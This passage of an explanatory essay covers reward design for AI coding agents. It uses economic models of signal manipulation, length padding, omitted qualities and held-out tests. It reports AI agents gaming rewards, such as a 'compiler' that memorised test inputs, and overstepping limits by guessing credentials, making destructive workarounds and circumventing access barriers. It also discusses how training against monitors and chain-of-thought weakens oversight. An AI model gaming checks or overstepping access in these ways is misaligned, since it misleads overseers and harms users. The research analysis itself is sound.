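The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences, and the second is the error from sites manipulating the signal in response to its weight. With a weight of 1, the signal predicts relevance perfectly until sites manipulate it. The error then rises to 1, the same as if the search engine had ignored the signal.

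A search engine could repeatedly collect new data and re-estimate the weight until it stops changing, at about 0.68, where the error is 0.32. But a weight of about 0.59 gives the lowest error, 0.29. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely increases the error on the existing data, because 0.68 is the best weight for those data, and it makes the next data more informative. The search engine then has to keep the weight at 0.59, even though sites manipulate so little at that weight that the best weight for the new data would be about 0.74.

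The best weight can be higher than the one that predicts best on unmanipulated data. If less relevant sites game the ranking much more than relevant ones, manipulation narrows the gaps between them, and a weight above 1 can help restore those gaps. Frankel and Kartik prove that this happens when the correlation between relevance and gaming ability is negative enough and manipulation is limited. In their model, though, the best weight is always below any positive weight at which repeated estimation would settle.

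*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the analysis to several signals. If the decision-maker can commit to a rule, the best weights depend on how accurately each signal measures quality and how much people differ in their ability to distort it. In one of Ball's examples, two equally accurate signals would each get a weight of 1/3 without manipulation, but the ability to distort the second varies twice as much as the ability to distort the first. The best weights are then about 0.33 for the first signal and 0.26 for the second. Dropping the second signal would be a mistake because it still contributes information.

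This approach has some empirical support. Ball cites a field experiment in which Björkegren and colleagues estimated how people would manipulate a scoring rule and adjusted the weights accordingly. Their rule outperformed one fitted without considering manipulation.

Ball also shows that choosing the weights at random doesn't help when the person being scored is indifferent to risk. That person responds to the average weight, so randomness only makes the decisions less accurate. Similarly, rotating a rubric's criteria at random during training would give a policy the same expected update as using their average, although it might save on grading costs. Keeping the formula secret is also a weak defence, because a policy learns what raises its reward by trial and error.

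Making manipulation harder can allow stronger incentives. If tidying cost the contractor nine times as much as in the earlier example, the best pay rate would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and the surplus from 0.25 to 0.45. Beyer, Guttman and Marinovic (2014), in *Optimal Contracts with Performance Manipulation*, reach a similar conclusion for managers who can misreport earnings. In their model, the best contract ties pay less strongly to reported earnings than it would if managers could not manipulate them. When misreporting is more costly, perhaps because of better corporate governance, managers do less of it and the firm is worth more.

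Partial improvements to a signal can increase gaming, though. Gans and Kominers, in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, consider markets that set wages or credit terms according to a metric. If most of the variation in the metric comes from gaming, removing some of that variation can lead to more gaming, because the market's reliance on the metric rises faster than the metric's exposure to gaming falls. This can't happen when the market assigns a fixed number of places by rank. A trainer risks the same problem by raising a signal's weight as soon as the signal improves.

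These models fit training imperfectly because their decision-maker wants an accurate score, whereas a trainer wants good outputs. In Frankel and Kartik's model, manipulation changes nothing that the decision-maker values. In training, rewarding a signal can teach a policy to do better work, which is a reason to give the signal more weight than accuracy alone would justify. The risk of harmful manipulation, such as deleting a failing test, is a reason to give it less.

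### How length stops predicting quality

Length is a simple case because a policy can easily change it. Suppose the coding agent explains each patch, and the trainer values the substance of the explanation but can only measure its length. In the reference outputs, substance has a standard deviation of 100 words, and padding varies independently with a standard deviation of 50 words. Length then has a correlation of 0.89 with substance, and the best estimate of substance rises by 0.8 words for each extra word of length.

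Once the trainer uses the estimate as a reward, the agent learns to pad, more on some tasks than on others. The variation in padding grows in proportion to the weight on length. In this example, the added padding has a standard deviation of 250 words at a weight of 1. The table applies Ball's formula to these invented numbers and shows squared errors as a share of the variance of substance, so ignoring length gives an error of 1.

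| Weight on length | Correlation of length with substance after training | Error of the estimate | Weight that would now predict best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | 2.76 | 0.19 |

The weight that predicted best before training, 0.80, is much worse than ignoring length. Refitting once would cut it to 0.19, but the agent would then pad less, and the next refit would raise the weight again. Repeated refitting would settle at 0.42. Committing to the best weight, 0.35, is only slightly better than that, so most of the benefit comes from taking manipulation into account at all.

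Length stops predicting substance once it is rewarded because real optimisers can learn a general habit of padding more easily than they learn to find more worth saying. In theory, the exact best response under a KL penalty would avoid this failure, because it leaves the mix of substance and padding at each length unchanged. A reward that rises steadily with length can also push the policy to lengths that were rare in the reference outputs, where a straight-line estimate may be wrong from the start.

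In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, summaries doubled in length under one reward but became shorter under a reward that measured factual consistency. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, so shortening may also have been a way to game the reward.

Reversing the sign of the weight therefore doesn't fully solve the problem. If the coding reward *R* penalizes patch length, the agent can write a more concise fix, but it can also omit error handling or pack several statements into one line. The best response depends on why length matters. When users pay for every token, the reward should include a length penalty, as Cognition's cost term does, because length measures a real cost. When length matters only as evidence of thoroughness, it is better to check what the explanation covers, because padding can't satisfy that check as easily. A length limit, like the one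 Liu and colleagues used for mathematics, lets the policy choose any length below it without rewarding further cuts.

Rubrics can fail in the same way as length, since a model can learn to mention a criterion without meeting it. This may partly explain why Gunjal and colleagues' rubric method gained much more on HealthBench, where the same model that judged answers during training also did the main grading, than on multiple-choice questions. The two benchmarks also test different abilities, so this failure may explain little of the gap.

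### What happens to the qualities nobody rewards

A trainer can also use accurate signals and still omit something important. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes but can include only some of them in an AI agent's objective. All the attributes draw on limited resources. The agent increases the value of its objective step by step and has no incentive to preserve the attributes left out of it.

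Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The table adds starting values and the assumption that no quantity can fall below zero.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Total in the objective | Total value |
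|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete objective works well at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce while diversity and well-being are plentiful. Total value peaks when all four are equal. After that, each gain in the objective lowers total value, and the final gain of 0.1 lowers it by almost 2.

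Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the much stronger result that optimising any fixed objective omitting an attribute eventually drives total value below any chosen level. This holds if pushing the attributes far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The harm therefore depends heavily on how far the omitted attributes can fall. In the table, value can't drop below 14.1 because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. A coding agent that neglects variable names can do only limited harm, but one that neglects security might expose every user's data. The theorem also describes optimisation that continues without limit, whereas training runs stop and a KL penalty discourages the policy from moving too far.

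The same model has two solutions to this problem. If the agent can leave the omitted attributes as they are, every gain in a suitable objective is a real gain. The KL penalty is a crude version of this, since it discourages all changes, not only harmful ones. The person can also revise the objective at regular intervals, each time including the attributes for which a little more of the limited resources would add the most value. In the table, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, when the person should stop the system or change its objective.

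Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revising the objective in this way guarantees improvement if the agent changes the world slowly compared with the revisions and doesn't waste resources. Without the second condition, an agent could destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Cursor's engineers do something similar when they add reward terms during training in response to unwanted behaviour, but this depends on someone noticing the behaviour in time.

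Weakening the incentive doesn't help in every model. Suppose an agent has a fixed budget of effort, and an hour spent on a bug's cause raises the test score by 2 points, while an hour spent on handling only the tested inputs raises it by 3. Any reward that rises with the test score, however small, favours the second method. In the contractor example, a lower rate helped because each kind of effort became harder as the contractor did more of it.

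*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) studies a setting with such a budget, in which rewards depend on a few coarse features of an output. No reward can produce certain combinations of qualities, and a larger budget only produces more of the combinations that were already possible. Merging the outputs of several copies of a model, each with a different reward, can sometimes achieve a combination that no single reward could. Otherwise the designer needs finer features, such as tests on inputs the agent has not seen.

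### Is distortion inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's theory directly to AI agents. They conclude that any agent optimised under a limited evaluation system will neglect the qualities that the system does not cover. "Reward hacking" is the usual name for getting a high score without doing what the designer wanted. Their argument starts from five axioms:

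- The quality of an output has several dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the designer cares about.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited amount of resources, such as computation, to divide among the dimensions.
- Combining tools creates new dimensions of quality, because a tool's output may be a poor input for another tool.

Let *w* be the value that the designer places on a dimension and *r* its weight in the reward. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the reward, and not the designer's actual goals, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then acts as if a covered dimension had the weight λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* and an uncovered one had only (1 − λ)*w*. Dividing this weight by *w* gives the distortion index:

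- covered dimension: *D* = λ*r*/*w* + (1 − λ)
- uncovered dimension: *D* = 1 − λ

Uncovered dimensions always have the lowest index, so the agent gives them too few resources. If all dimensions are equally easy to improve, a covered dimension gets too many resources when the reward gives it more weight than the designer does. In Wang and Huang's example, evaluators favour long answers but the designer wants concise ones, and the index predicts that the agent will write too much. A designer could calculate the index before releasing a model, because software can compute how a reward model responds to each feature. The designer would still have to estimate *w* and λ, and the paper does not test the index on a trained model.

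Suppose a coding agent's trainer values correctness, speed, readability and security equally, but rewards only correctness and speed. Let λ = 0.6 and set every *w* and *r* to 1, so the index is 1 for the rewarded qualities and 0.4 for the others. The agent has 100 units of computation, and each quality equals the square root of the units spent on it. An ideal agent would spend 25 units on each quality, for a value of 20. The agent in the model spends about 43 units on each rewarded quality and 7 on each of the others, for a value of 18.4.

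This conclusion depends on the fixed budget. If *r* were almost zero, the agent would weight all four qualities nearly equally and come close to the ideal, because in this model it uses its whole budget and partly shares the trainer's goals even without a reward. The reward can help only by correcting the agent's priorities, which needed no correction here. In practice, developers train models because rewards make them more capable. If training made the agent's computation 50% more productive, the value would be 22.5 despite the distortion, which is more than the ideal agent achieved before. The theorem compares the trained agent with an ideal agent that has the same resources, so it doesn't show that training on an incomplete reward is worse than not training.

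Even within the model, the trainer can reduce neglect of the uncovered qualities by covering more of them, putting less weight on the covered ones, or finding a way to lower λ so that the agent cares more about the designer's goals. Wang and Huang recommend better coverage and lower λ, and accept that uncovered qualities can benefit when the same work improves several qualities. Careful reasoning, for example, may make a patch both more correct and more secure.

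### Tools and the cost of coverage

The claim about tools rests on counting. Wang and Huang assume that *T* tools create at least

*T* + α · *T*(*T* − 1)/2

dimensions of quality, where α is the fraction of pairs that interact in a meaningful way. If α is 0.2, ten tools create at least 19 dimensions and a hundred tools create at least 1,090. An evaluation team that covers one dimension per tool would see its coverage fall from at most 53% to at most 9%. The coverage must approach zero as the number of tools grows, unless the evaluation budget grows as fast as the square of that number.

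Wang and Huang conclude that distortion becomes steadily worse as agents gain tools. The last step of their proof assumes that less coverage always means more distortion, which their model does not guarantee. With the same square-root returns and weights as in the coding example, the agent loses 8% of the ideal value when the reward covers half the qualities, and almost 10% when it covers 29%. When the reward covers only 1%, the loss falls to about 1%, because so few rewarded qualities draw few resources away from the rest.

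The conclusion does hold in this example if the average weight across all qualities stays fixed while the reward covers fewer of them. The weight on each covered quality then rises as coverage falls, and the loss grows from 14% at half coverage to 83% at 1%. So the danger depends on both how much the evaluation leaves out and how strongly the trainer rewards what it covers.

Counting dimensions can also understate what one check covers. A single test of whether a web page works may depend on dozens of tools and their interactions. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is. But every training reward is a single number, and in their model a score equal to the designer's total value would lead the agent to the ideal allocation. The contractor's pay for *x* − *y* was also a single number. A useful score changes with value when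 the agent changes its behaviour, and a broad outcome check may do this better than many narrow ones.

Wang and Huang propose testing the claim about tools by giving the same model different numbers of tools and measuring the qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover, but they don't report running this experiment. A useful version would also vary the strength of the reward, to separate the effect of having more tools from that of rewarding the same few signals more strongly.

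Economists have also suggested responding to poor coverage by choosing a different agent. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) study a manager who divides resources between one goal that is easy to measure and a second that is not. Tying pay more strongly to the second goal's measure encourages gaming, so the firm bases pay mainly on the first. The firm then does best to hire a manager who cares more about the second goal than it does, because this bias offsets the pay incentive to favor the first.

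By analogy, a trainer could start with a model that is unusually careful about security and then reward it for passing tests. A KL penalty would help preserve that caution but slow improvement on the tests. Without the penalty, long training could erase the caution, whereas Chaigneau and Sahuguet assume that the manager's preferences stay fixed.

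## Informative signals kept out of the reward

A trainer can also protect an informative signal from manipulation by leaving it out of the reward, and then use it to check the trained model. Holmström's theorem doesn't cover this second use, because the principal can work out how the agent will respond to a contract and so has nothing to check afterwards. A trainer can't predict what a policy will learn, and the reward is weak evidence of what it has learned, because the reward tends to rise whether the policy has learned to fix bugs or to exploit the score.

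### The argument for holding a signal out

The case for a held-out signal rests on four premises:

- The trainer needs evidence about the trained policy that the reward does not provide.
- Rewarding the signal would make it less informative.
- No other signal could do the checking as well.
- The trainer can act on the result of the check.

Each premise can fail. A trainer who could observe the value of every result would need no separate check. Some signals, unlike explanation length, are hard to raise without doing better work, so they stay informative when rewarded. The trainer may have another check with unrelated errors. A trainer who can do only one run, and will release the model regardless, gains little from learning that it is bad.

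The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the argument with a developer whose training methods produce a model with the intended goals only 10% of the time. A test passes 90% of the good models and 10% of the bad ones, but a small change would make a bad model pass. If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, training will probably make that small change, and a model that passes will still be good only about 10% of the time.

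Suppose the developer instead tests each finished model, discards it if it fails and tries another method. Each model has a 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 chance of being good and passing, and a 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 chance of being bad and passing. Half of the models that pass are therefore good, but the developer has to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes. This assumes that the methods succeed or fail independently. If they share a flaw, trying another one helps less.

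The main objection is that an unused signal leaves a known fault uncorrected. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* makes this point with Bayes' rule:

odds that a passing model is good = [P(pass if good) / P(pass if bad)] × odds that any model is good

Training on the test can make the test a weaker check (the first factor) while making more models good (the second). If it made 60% of models good and every model then passed, the test would be useless as a check. But the developer would get a good model 60% of the time after one run, instead of 50% of the time after five or six. According to the essay, this is more likely when the signal can steer a model early in training, before the model is capable enough to fool the test. Both essays rely on assumptions about how training responds to the test, so they show what the choice depends on but don't settle it.

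A trainer can sometimes correct a fault that hidden tests reveal without adding those tests to the reward. If the tests show that the coding agent's patches fail when two features interact, the trainer can write new tests of such interactions for the reward and keep the original ones hidden as a check.

### Four degrees of use

A trainer can keep a signal out of the reward and still use it to choose among checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during training) or to decide when to stop training. The table compares, in bits, how much information can pass from the signal into the model. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

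| Use of the signal | When it affects the model | Most information passed |
|---|---|---|
| Term in the reward | At every update | 256,000 bits |
| Choice among 8 checkpoints | Once, after training | 3 bits |
| Stopping rule with 8 possible stopping points | When training stops | 3 bits |
| Final report only | Never | 0 bits |

If the trainer saves eight checkpoints without using the held-out signal and then picks the one with the highest held-out score, the signal affects the released model only through that choice. The choice carries at most three bits, because 2³ = 8, whether the trainer ran ten hidden tests or ten thousand. If the signal is instead a term in the reward, 500 updates with eight attempts at each of 64 tasks per update produce 256,000 pass-or-fail verdicts, or at most 256,000 bits. Many of these verdicts are predictable from the others, so the real amount is smaller, but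 the optimiser can still use them to search for outputs that the signal overrates.

Choosing among eight checkpoints by their hidden-test scores uses at most three bits of information, but it can still do harm. The highest-scoring checkpoint may be one that happens to exploit a flaw in the tests. However, selection can only pick from the existing checkpoints, whereas a reward term can train the policy to exploit the flaw.

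Some signals can be left out of training and applied when people use the model. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, studies models that predict probabilities. Suppose a model predicts whether a patch is good, and accepting a bad patch is nine times as bad as rejecting a good one. The user should accept a patch only if its probability of being good is at least 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. A developer could instead build this preference into training by weighting the two errors differently. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, the model then learns to distinguish fewer cases, and the user can't recover the lost distinctions if the relative harm of the errors changes. Building the preference into training can be better when users find it too hard to apply the threshold themselves. Gans also finds that training a language model on human preferences improves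 it when the objective is stable and correct.

### Reusing a holdout

A final report doesn't affect the model it describes, but it affects the next one if the trainer changes the training in response. Statisticians face the same problem with a holdout, the data they set aside to check a result. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a holdout gives a valid estimate for a model that doesn't depend on it. Once the analyst has used the holdout to tune settings or choose features, the next model depends on it and may fit chance patterns in that data.

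Suppose that for any model chosen in advance, the holdout gives a misleading result with probability at most β. If earlier results influence the choice of a later model only through *k* bits, they can lead to at most 2ᵏ different models, so the holdout gives a misleading result for the chosen model with probability at most 2ᵏβ.

For example, if the holdout contains 1,000 independent coding tasks, a standard inequality shows that the probability of one model's measured pass rate exceeding its true rate by more than 5 percentage points is at most 0.7%. For the best of eight checkpoints, the bound is eight times higher, at 5.4%. The trainer could bring it back to 0.7% by using about 1,400 tasks. Five rounds of choosing among eight models, each building on the last, would pass up to 15 bits from the holdout and need about 3,100 tasks for the same bound. A reward term that passed 256,000 bits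 would need more than 35 million tasks, so in practice the bound gives no assurance.

Trainers can get more use out of a holdout by revealing less about it. With Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout method, an analyst checks whether a result on the training data also holds on the holdout. If the two averages are close, the analyst learns only that they agree; otherwise, the analyst gets the holdout average with random noise added. The number of questions the method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

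These guarantees cover only the error that comes from the random choice of holdout tasks. If the hidden tests require an arbitrary function name, as some benchmark tests do, a larger holdout will give a more precise estimate that still contains the error from those tests.

### Visible and hidden tests

Several recent experiments measure how far visible tests overstate the quality of an agent's code. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. Each task had a written specification and, on average, 59 visible tests that checked features one at a time and 93 hidden tests that combined them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would need both in one query. The specification required such combinations, so a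 complete solution would pass both sets.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, one of the agents, scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how it searched for solutions. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks whose reference solution had more than 25,000. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap.

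Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking, but *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones does not prove cheating. In its coding experiments, a solution counts as reward hacking only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers designed to pass them. The weaker models in *SpecBench* had larger gaps, perhaps because they found it harder to make features work together. Either way, the visible score overstated the quality of the code, and a trainer deciding whether to release a model needs to know that. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, since an agent that exploits the tests needs a better reward, while one that lacks the skill may only need more training.

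The *SpecBench* agents searched for solutions without parameter updates, so the gaps could differ after reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) applies the same design to training. It trained four small open models with GRPO on 1,461 programming problems, using a reward based on a test evaluator with loopholes. A strict evaluator also graded the submissions, but only as an audit, so the difference between the two pass rates shows how much of the reward was undeserved. Such gaps need not be large or growing, as the experiments in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* showed for ordinary weak tests.

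Clear instructions also seem to reduce cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that proprietary coding agents cheated far more often on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, although it compared only 9 ambiguous problems with 145 clear ones.

### What developers exclude from training

In an April 2026 risk assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic says it does not train directly on its alignment audits, its monitoring of reinforcement learning or its monitoring of released models. It also filters the public test sets used in its alignment evaluations out of the training data and avoids building close copies of those evaluations for training. The company reasons that a model trained on an evaluation might do well on it in a narrow way, so the result would no longer reflect how the model behaves in comparable situations. Training against a monitoring signal can also make it less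 reliable.

Anthropic still acts on the problems these checks reveal. For each problem, staff build a simple separate test that recreates it and try out fixes on that test. The training data for the fix comes from a source separate from both the check and the test. For example, early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed problems such as destructive workarounds. The company added training tasks that penalised such behaviour without copying the situations where it had appeared. Improvement in those situations would therefore be evidence that the training had generalised.

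This procedure partly addresses the objection about uncorrected faults, but it is slow. Fixes for one group of behaviours took several months, and Anthropic chose not to correct some known issues because it had not investigated their causes thoroughly enough.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that some computer-use tasks had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and that related behaviour appeared in held-out tasks. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from future training runs, so the held-out tasks could stay out of the reward. The company acknowledges that external evaluators, not these internal evaluations, caught some recent incidents.

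OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes some evaluations that were built only after training had finished. In one, the agent meets a barrier during office work, such as an access-denied error. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol model tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for GPT-6 Astra. Because the evaluation did not exist during training, this drop is evidence that Astra's better behaviour extends to new situations. OpenAI warns that even a test with no failures doesn't establish reliability elsewhere. It also suggests that if a model reasons about how it will be graded during an evaluation, that evaluation should be treated much like one the model saw in training.

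Keeping a signal out of the reward also requires reliable engineering. Anthropic's policy excludes the model's written reasoning from the reward, but a technical error exposed this reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The same error affected two earlier models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes another lapse in one of those models and argues that the company should have responded by preventing a repeat. A Webull news item reports a later estimate of at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with new controls intended to bring the figure below 0.1%.

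### When to hold a signal out

The choice depends on how much the policy would learn from the signal, how easily it could manipulate the signal, and whether another independent check exists. The rule that follows is an inference from the arguments above.

In the earlier example of tests and a reviewer, rewarding both signals raised the share of genuine fixes to 86%, while rewarding the tests alone raised it to 77%, so holding the reviewer out of the reward lowers the share by 9 percentage points. Suppose that training goes wrong with probability *p* and leaves only 40% genuine fixes. A reviewer outside the reward would expose the failure, and the trainer could repeat the run and reach 77%. If the reviewer's score were part of the reward, the policy might have learned to satisfy the reviewer, and the failure could go unnoticed. If it did, the expected share would be 86 − 46*p*. Ignoring the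 cost of repeated runs, holding the reviewer out is better if *p* is above about 20%. If a second check would expose the failure anyway, the trainer should include the reviewer's score in the reward.

The table applies this reasoning to the coding agent.

| Signal | Contribution to learning | Ease of manipulation | Other independent check | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, *T* | Large | Moderate | Hidden tests and people | Reward most tests, hide the rest |
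| Step grader, *G* | Small if the tests are strong | High | Tests | Choose among checkpoints |
| Reviewer, *J* | Moderate | Moderate | Few for readability | Reward a model's score, keep people for the final report |
| Patch length, *L* | Small | Very high | Reviewer | Warn the trainer during training |

Tests are too useful for training to leave out of the reward entirely, but the trainer can use some in the reward and keep the others hidden. The hidden tests should differ in kind from the rewarded ones, as in *SpecBench*, because more tests of the same kind could miss the same faults.

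The step grader is a good candidate for holding out of the reward when the tests are strong, because the agent can win its approval by narrating its work. With weak tests, the grader adds much more to the estimate of a patch's value, so there is a strong reason to reward its approval if hidden tests or human reviewers can check the result.

The trainer can have a model score every training attempt cheaply and have people review a sample of the finished agent's patches. A second model would be a weaker final check than people, because language models share many errors.

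Patch length is more useful as a warning than as part of the reward. If it suddenly rises or falls, the trainer can pause the run and read some patches. The reward should still include length if longer patches make users worse off.
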